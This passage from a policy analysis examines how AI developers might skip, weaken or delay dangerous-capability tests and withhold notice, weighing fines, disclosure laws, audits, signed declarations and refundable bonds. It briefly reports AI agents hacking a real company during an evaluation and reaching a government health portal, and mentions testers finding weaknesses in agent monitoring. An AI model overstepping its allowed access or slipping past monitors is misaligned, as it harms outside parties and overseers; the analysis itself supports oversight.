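| As having a 10% chance of being dangerous | $50 million | Doesn't test | Doesn't test |
| As having a 20% chance | $100 million | Tests | Doesn't test |
| As certainly dangerous | $500 million | Tests | Tests |

A moderate penalty persuades developers that expect good results to test, but those with the most reason to worry still prefer not to know. In this example, the suspicious developer would run the test only if officials treated an untested model as at least 41% likely to be dangerous. The law on wilful blindness gives that developer another reason to test, but only if somebody could show that it avoided the test on purpose.

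### Weak tests, late tests and movable thresholds

A developer that has to test can still choose how thoroughly to do it. Suppose officials treat untested models as certainly dangerous but accept any test, and a weak test misses a dangerous capability half the time. With the weak test, the developer in the example loses $25 million on average instead of $50 million. The suspicious developer saves $100 million, so it has the strongest reason to test badly. A duty to test therefore needs a minimum standard for elicitation.

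President Biden's 2023 executive order made developers report some test results. But as Hastings-Woodhouse points out, it didn't require them to run particular evaluations or to report that particular capabilities had emerged. A developer could test lightly, report that it had found nothing, and still comply.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model do harm. Companies that sign the code of practice also promise to try about as hard to draw out a capability as a realistic attacker would. Regulators still have to judge whether a developer tried hard enough, and they need detailed records or their own tests to do so.

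Weak tests aren't always deliberate. Anthropic's public history of its scaling policy (2026) includes an October 2024 review of the policy's first year. According to the review, some evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as having the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. The latest round of testing had also finished three days after the three-month deadline. Anthropic thought it unlikely that it had substantially underestimated the model, and said testers had used the extra days to improve their methods. It then extended the testing interval to six months so that they wouldn't have to rush.

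A developer trying to hide a capability would be unlikely to have published this, so the review is better evidence of how difficult testing is than of bad faith. But the longer interval meant that a dangerous capability could go unnoticed for longer. Version 3.4 of the policy sets deadlines for reports but no fixed interval for tests. Stelling and colleagues scored the 2025 frameworks of OpenAI, Meta and xAI at 0% for how often each company commits to test. They scored Google DeepMind's at 10%, after the company replaced a set schedule with a promise of "regular" evaluations.

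Late testing matters most when a developer uses a model internally for months before selling it. During that time, someone could steal the model, or it could speed up the developer's research faster than officials expect. Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers report internal models' scores on certain benchmarks every 90 days, or after each major update if that comes sooner. They acknowledge that the more complex tests are expensive and hard to run reliably.

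Developers also decide what counts as crossing a threshold. Stelling and colleagues report that xAI published a draft framework with specific capability thresholds, released Grok 4 in July 2025 with hacking abilities above the draft's limit, and then left the thresholds out of the final version in August. Google DeepMind's earlier framework gave doubling the pace of AI research as an example of dangerous acceleration. In version 3.0, the company dropped the figure and kept only the phrase "substantially accelerating".

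Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is more specific but very high. A model crosses it if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has probably doubled the speed of AI progress. In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that the threshold isn't met if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if it would be dramatically slower without AI, because the company wants to identify the start of a runaway acceleration. This threshold may be sensible for deciding when to strengthen safeguards, but a government would want to hear much sooner that AI was doing most of the research.

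Some revisions are legitimate, because early thresholds were often poor guesses and a developer that could never correct them would have to follow rules it knew to be wrong. Stelling and colleagues accept this and ask developers to publish their reasons with each change, as Anthropic did at length for version 3.0. A stricter rule would let a developer change a threshold for future models but not for a model it had already begun to test.

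### Why developers test anyway

The example left out what a developer gains by knowing about the capability. Suppose that if the model has the dangerous capability and nobody notices, there is a 30% chance of an incident that costs the developer $3 billion. With a 10% chance that the model has the capability, the expected loss is 0.1 × 0.3 × $3 billion, or $90 million. If a test would let the developer prevent the incident, it is worth running even though it costs $52 million on average. But if other people would bear two thirds of the damage, the test saves the developer only $30 million, which is less than it costs, so the developer is better off not testing.

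Developers also learn about some dangers while building products. Customers pay for models that write and repair software, and a company that measures those skills will learn a lot about how well its model can hack. A developer can probably avoid finding out whether its model could help make biological weapons more easily, because a serious test requires specialists and experiments that no ordinary product needs. A developer also has to know what its model can do before it can design safeguards, and safety researchers might leave a company that forbade them to test for dangers.

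Outsiders also test models, and they can find problems a developer has missed. Charnock and colleagues describe how a researcher at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring its AI agents and found several new weaknesses. Earlier, American and British government testers found ways around safeguards that Anthropic and OpenAI had let them examine before release. These tests were of safeguards rather than dangerous capabilities.

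In each of these cases the developer had agreed to the test. None of the 12 frameworks that Stelling and colleagues graded included a promise to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference. Anthropic has since made a more limited promise. Under version 3.4 of its framework, outside reviewers of its risk reports can publish their concerns as long as they don't reveal confidential information. But Anthropic has to commission such a review only if the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, requests one, or if a model crosses the company's threshold for automated research and the public report omits important information.

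Once a model is on sale, outsiders can look for dangers without the developer's permission, as Amazon's researchers showed with Fable. A developer that plans to release a model can therefore expect others to run any tests it skips, and may prefer to know the results first. This reason to test doesn't apply to a model kept for internal use.

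## Proving that a developer withheld notice

Outsiders can't test a model that a developer keeps for its own use. If the developer finds that such a model has a dangerous capability and tells nobody, officials may suspect this later, but they usually need proof before they can impose a fine. They have to show that the model had the capability, that the developer knew about it, that the developer had a duty to notify the government, and that it didn't do so adequately. The developer avoids the fine if it can cast enough doubt on any one of these points.

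### What officials have to show

Test results depend on how testers draw out a model's abilities, so officials may struggle to show that a model had a capability at a particular time. Suppose a developer's testers reported in March that a model couldn't break into a power company's network, and government testers find in October that it can. The government's testers may have had better tools, more time or a later version of the model. They could check whether the March version had the capability by testing it with their own methods, but only the developer has a copy.

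Even if the March version had the capability, the developer may not have known. One engineer may have watched the model solve a difficult hacking task and thought it was a fluke. Another may have noticed something odd in a network log, while their manager saw only an average score. Together, these observations might have led someone to conclude that the model was dangerous, but perhaps nobody had all of them.

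The law can make knowledge easier or harder to prove. California's SB 53 requires a developer to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of "discovering" it, according to the text in AGORA's database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). New York will allow only 72 hours. According to the New York State Senate's text, the 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to support a "reasonable belief" that one has. If a California developer's engineers have been discussing an incident for a month, the developer can argue that it was still investigating. A New York developer would have to argue that a month of discussion had given it no reasonable belief that an incident had occurred, which is much harder.

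Those deadlines are for incidents. SB 53 comes closest to requiring disclosure of capabilities when it makes a large developer publish a report with each new model, summarising the results of its catastrophic-risk assessments. A developer that left out an alarming result would probably break the law. But this duty begins only at release, and the developer may redact details to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It can also dispute whether a result pointed to a catastrophic risk, since the law counts only risks that are "foreseeable and material".

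Outsiders can rarely tell whether a developer gave notice, because notices are confidential. SB 53 exempts incident reports and summaries of internal risk from California's public-records law, and companies don't have to say whether they took part in the federal review. A developer might claim that it mentioned the capability in a phone call, or that officials learned of it when they tested the model. Officials can check their own files, but they may not want to reveal that they received a warning and did nothing.

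### The breaches of summer 2026

The public evidence of late notice from AI developers is about incidents. The Hugging Face breach itself shows that OpenAI's models could hack a real company. It is much harder to establish what OpenAI knew beforehand, because it was running the evaluation to measure the models' hacking skills and could truthfully say that it was still finding out what they could do.

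In July, Arnold and Llerena listed questions that the public record didn't yet answer, including how OpenAI detected the breach, how long that took, whether it had seen similar incidents before and how quickly it told those affected. Anyone accusing OpenAI of withholding notice would need the answers to establish when the company knew about the breach.

It was also unclear whether the breach had to be reported, because state law required a report only if the breach met every condition of the clause on models that deceive their developer. Arnold and Llerena think it arguably met the condition that the test wasn't designed to elicit the deception, since OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking in a closed environment, not to provoke an attack on a real company. They are less sure about the other two conditions, deception and increased catastrophic risk. If a court had a 70% chance of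 accepting each of three independent conditions, it would have only about a one-in-three chance of accepting them all. Officials may also be unable to judge whether such conditions are met without the information a report would give them.

Outsiders can't look up whether OpenAI filed a report in California, but they may learn something from the state's annual report on incidents. The Office of Emergency Services must produce it from January 2027, with developers' names removed. If it contains no incidents, then OpenAI filed nothing, the office hadn't reviewed OpenAI's filing, or the office didn't consider the event described to be a critical safety incident.

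In a second case, OpenAI's agents gained access on 18 June to an online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 12 weeks after the intrusion. For at least the first six of those weeks OpenAI didn't know about the intrusion, so it can't have been withholding notice. It then took 10 to 40 days to tell the government, depending on when in August it found out. That would have been too late under a 72-hour rule like New York's, but under a 15-day rule like California's it would have been late only if OpenAI found out before 26 August. The state laws probably didn't cover the intrusion anyway, since it isn't known to have injured anyone.

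The Reuters report carried by CNA showed that these delays were not isolated. But a late disclosure doesn't prove that a company was hiding an incident, even if outsiders found it first, because the company may not have known about it.

Developers have almost certainly hidden more cases than are known, because a case becomes known only when somebody discovers it or the developer confesses. The known cases also understate the share that involve dangerous capabilities. Suppose developers hide ten incidents and ten dangerous capabilities, and outsiders discover six of the incidents but only one of the capabilities. Capabilities would then make up one in seven of the known cases, even though they were half of everything hidden.

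### What companies hid about cyberattacks

In *Do Firms Under-Report Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018), Eli Amir, Shai Levi and Tsafrir Livne summarise their study estimating what companies hide about attacks on their own computers. They collected cases of cyberattacks on listed companies from 2010 to 2015 and separated the attacks that companies had disclosed from those they had known about but withheld until outsiders found them. They measured the damage by the fall in each company's market value.

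When companies disclosed an attack immediately, their value fell by an average of 0.72% over the next month. When outsiders discovered a withheld attack, it fell by 3.56%. Investors may have been punishing some companies for the concealment as well as the attack. But the researchers also compared the attacks using companies' own damage estimates and an index of severity, and again found that companies had withheld the worse ones. Withheld attacks that never surfaced might still have been milder, since large data thefts leave more traces.

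To estimate when companies disclose, the researchers used Dye's model, in which investors can't be sure that managers have any news. They calculated that managers disclose an attack only if investors already think there is about a 40% chance that one has happened. That figure depends on the model's assumptions and wouldn't carry over directly to AI developers. But the result suggests that officials can get more disclosure by having good grounds for suspicion, even without proof.

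Companies had to disclose only "material" attacks, and they most often justified their silence by calling an attack immaterial. The researchers suspected that the real reason was fear of lawsuits, which follow disclosure almost automatically. Companies that did not disclose attacks tended to have weaker corporate governance and fewer analysts following them.

A clear duty to report seems to help. Amir, Levi and Livne (2019) found that managers were less likely to trade shares on their knowledge of an undisclosed attack when state law clearly required them to report it than when disclosure was left to their discretion.

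All this evidence is about incidents, which people outside the company can reveal. Customers and credit card companies exposed a breach at the retailer Target, and hackers exposed one at LinkedIn by posting stolen passwords to get help cracking them. An unreleased model has no customers or thieves who could reveal a dangerous capability, so developers can probably hide capabilities more easily than these companies hid attacks.

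### How large a fine would have to be

Suppose a developer gains $50 million by keeping quiet about a capability. There is a 0.5 chance that the omission ever surfaces. If it does, there is a 0.5 chance that officials can prove the developer knew, and then a 0.4 chance that a court finds it had a duty to tell them. These numbers are invented. The overall chance of a penalty is

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.1

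The developer therefore pays a tenth of the fine on average, so the fine must be at least ten times the gain, or $500 million, to make silence unprofitable. This is the same calculation as in the self-reporting model, with the chance of detection split into its parts. The table compares the $500 million with the maximum fines in three laws.

| Law | Maximum fine | Largest gain from silence that the fine can offset |
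|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | $1 million per violation | $100,000 |
| New York's RAISE Act, first violation | $1 million | $100,000 |
| New York's RAISE Act, later violations | $3 million | $300,000 |
| EU AI Act | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $60 million for a developer with a turnover of $20 billion |

The penalty clause in Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.15* (2025) sets California's maximum and ties the amount to the severity of the violation. A company with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes. One omission could break the laws of California, New York and Illinois at once, but reaching the $500 million in the example would take 500 fines of $1 million.

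Legislators had considered larger fines. Amendments in California cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million and limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm, according to a State Assembly analysis. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* gives New York's original maximums as $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. In the example, even a $30 million fine would offset a gain of only $3 million. Private lawsuits won't make up the difference in New York, because the State Senate's text of the law gives nobody a right to sue over a violation.

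The EU's fine is the only one in the table large enough to matter to a big developer. Article 101 of the AI Act lets the European Commission fine a developer that broke the rules through negligence, so it doesn't have to prove that the developer knew about the danger. The Commission can also fine a developer for giving incomplete or misleading answers to its requests for information. But it can fine only developers that broke one of the Act's rules, and those rules don't require a developer to report every dangerous capability as soon as it finds one.

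Raising the chance of a penalty also makes fines more effective. The next table shows how large the fine would have to be if officials raised one or all of the three probabilities to 0.9.

| Probability raised to 0.9 | Overall chance of a penalty | Fine needed to offset a $50 million gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | $500 million |
| The omission surfaces | 18% | $278 million |
| Officials prove knowledge | 18% | $278 million |
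| A court finds a duty | 23% | $222 million |
| All three | 73% | $69 million |

Clarifying the duty helps most in this example because it starts from the lowest probability. It may also be the easiest improvement, since legislators can make it by redrafting a clause, whereas better detection takes staff and access to the companies.

Developers risk more than fines. The June order took Anthropic's models off the market without any proof that the company had withheld anything. The threat of such an order gives a developer a much stronger reason to be open than the threat of a fine alone. But officials who can punish on suspicion will sometimes punish a developer that hid nothing.

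### Who might find out

Outsiders and insiders see different parts of a developer's work, so few of them can prove both what a model could do and what the developer knew.

| Source | What it can reveal | What it usually misses |
|---|---|---|
| Government testers | What a model can do when they test it | Models the developer doesn't submit, and its own earlier results |
| Rivals and customers | What a released model can do | Unreleased models and internal discussions |
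| Independent researchers | Weaknesses in released models, and traces of escaped agents | Anything that stays inside the company |
| Whistleblowers | What staff knew, and who decided not to report it | Work on other teams |
| External auditors | Whether the company followed its own procedures | Matters outside the scope of the audit |
| Embedded evaluators | Internal models and results as they arrive | Projects that are closed to them |
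| Retained test logs | Which tests ran, when, and what they found | Tests that never ran, and conversations about the results |

Government testers can provide strong evidence of a capability, but their involvement can weaken the case that the developer withheld notice. If the testers had the model for a month, the developer can argue that they had ample opportunity to find the capability themselves. A testing agreement should therefore state that access to the model doesn't replace a written account of what the developer already knows.

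Rival developers have the motive and the skill to expose one another. But a rival may exaggerate, or keep quiet because its own model has the same unreported capability.

Whistleblowers are often the best source on what a developer knew. California's law protects employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. They can therefore report a capability before it causes harm. Developers must notify these employees of their rights every year, and whistleblowers are entitled to monthly updates on the investigation (Morrison Foerster, 2025). New York's legislature dropped both whistleblower protections and outside audits from its final law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

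An evaluator with access to internal models can check a developer's account before anything goes wrong. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave the evaluation group METR access to their most capable internal models for a joint risk assessment. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that a regulator without such access can hardly verify a developer's claims about its internal models. They still think developers have little incentive to mislead, because their published frameworks and reports give regulators a written record to use against them later. That argument is weaker for a capability nobody else discovers, since regulators would have nothing to compare with the record.

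Embedded evaluators, such as those Anthropic has paid for, work inside a company for long periods and could be present when it gets an alarming result. Whether they can expose a developer that withholds notice depends on whether they can tell the government what they see without asking the company first. If the developer can end their contract or veto their reports, the evaluators may help it improve its safety without making it more likely to be caught withholding notice.

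### Audits and records

On 3 December the signatories of the September accord accepted its deadlines for outside audits. CNA reported that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed that by 31 December 2026 they would hire auditors, form internal teams to monitor model safety, and announce a process for setting up internal controls. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and each company will "aim" to have its oversight committee meet by the same date.

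The White House described these controls as a way to stop models from accessing other systems "in unexpected ways", so they are mainly about incidents. An auditor who checks them may confirm that a model can't escape its test environment but never see the results of tests of whether the model can help someone make biological weapons. The accord is also voluntary, and the companies hire the auditors. An auditor would be much more useful for proving that a company withheld notice if the audit contract let the auditor compare the company's full list of test results with what the company had told officials.

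The federal incident practices of October 2026 would improve the evidence. They recommend tamper-resistant logs, which the National Law Review explains should be time-stamped and include the agent's recorded reasoning. Developers should also preserve the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), intermediate versions and network logs as far as an investigation needs them. If a developer keeps the March version of a model and its logs, officials can test the model in October and check the logs to see whether the developer's testers had seen the same thing.

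The practices also define incidents more usefully than the state laws do. A "control incident" occurs when an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the operator's rules or security measures. The definition doesn't require injury or deception, so the Hugging Face breach would almost certainly qualify. But actions that an attacker tricks the agent into taking count as instructed, so developers could disagree about a case in which an attacker played only a small part.

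These practices are voluntary, and they don't include preserving a model just because it did alarmingly well on a test. SB 53 requires developers to keep records for five years, but only of the material they redact from documents they publish under the law. A developer could therefore delete the log of a worrying test that it never mentioned to anyone. Requiring developers to keep the results of all their tests for dangerous capabilities would close this gap.

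### Signed statements that there is nothing to report

Officials can also make silence easier to punish by requiring a nil declaration, a signed statement that the developer has nothing to report. Each quarter, a senior executive might list the models the company has trained and the tests it has run, then confirm that it has reported every result above an agreed threshold. An executive who knew of an unreported result would have to disclose it, refuse to sign or make a false statement.

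To prove a violation, officials can then compare the finding with the signed statement instead of arguing over whether an unclear duty covered it. If this raises the chance that a court finds a violation from 40% to 80%, the overall chance of a penalty in the earlier example doubles to 20%, and the fine needed to offset a $50 million gain falls to $250 million. A person who knowingly signs a false statement to a federal agency can also go to prison, and the company can't take that punishment for them.

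California already bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and so does New York's law, according to the New York State Senate's text. Both exempt statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. New York may not need a new law to introduce nil declarations, in which developers state that they have nothing to report. Under *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429* (Public.Law, 2026), the office overseeing the Act may consider additional reporting requirements from January 2027 if they would help safety and transparency.

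An executive who only has to declare "I am not aware of any dangerous capability" has an incentive not to learn of one, so the form should require the executive to list the staff they questioned and the records they checked. If the heads of the testing teams signed their own statements first, an alarming result would be more likely to reach the executive.

A signed declaration does little by itself to reveal a hidden result, but it makes whistleblowing easier. An employee who knows that the company's declaration is false has a clear violation to report and doesn't have to persuade anyone that an ambiguous test result was dangerous.

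*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes another way to hold a developer to its own written claims. Before releasing a model, the developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument that the model doesn't pose a national security risk. For example, it might claim that the model can't help someone without security expertise find and exploit software flaws. The developer would have to notify the government within 24 hours of discovering any event that weakened one of these claims.

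Ortega modelled this on rules for nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research. He calls these events incidents, but they would seem to include a test in which the model did something the developer had said it couldn't do, so his trigger could cover some capabilities that have caused no harm. Officials would also have the power to examine the model and the relevant documents, so they wouldn't depend on the developer's summary. But the proposal covers only publicly released models, and a developer could avoid many reports by making modest claims, so officials would have to reject a case that was too vague for later evidence to weaken.

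### A refundable bond

A government may struggle to collect a very large fine after years in court. Kolt and colleagues suggest that developers could instead pay money upfront when they join a voluntary reporting scheme, and get it back in stages if they take part in good faith. They propose this to make developers' promises more credible, but don't say how large the payment should be or who should judge good faith.

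Developers and the government could agree on a bond much larger than $1 million without waiting for a legislature to raise its fines. They could also define in the contract which findings developers must report. If that raised the chance of establishing a duty to 0.9, a bond of $222 million would offset the $50 million gain from silence. But the developer would lose about $13 million a year if the bond earned 4% interest and the money could have earned 10% elsewhere. A large developer might accept that loss, but a small one might have to stay out of the scheme.

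Returning the money in stages weakens the bond over time. If the developer got back a fifth of the $222 million each year, about $89 million would remain after three years. At the same chance of a penalty, that would offset a gain of only $20 million, even though the developer's models would probably be more dangerous by then. The bond should therefore stay at full size while the developer trains frontier models, and for several years afterwards so that omissions have time to surface.

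Whoever decides whether the developer loses its money also needs to be independent. A developer that has deposited $222 million with the government may fear that officials will keep it after a political dispute. Officials may hesitate to take it from a company whose models they use. An arbitrator chosen by both sides would be more credible, but would still need evidence that the developer had hidden something.

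A bond would probably work better if the developer could lose it for breaking rules that are easy to check, such as filing declarations on time, keeping test logs and giving auditors access to them. If officials could prove a missing log 95% of the time, a bond of about $53 million would offset a $50 million gain. A developer that deleted a log to hide an alarming result would then lose the bond even if nobody found out what the log contained.
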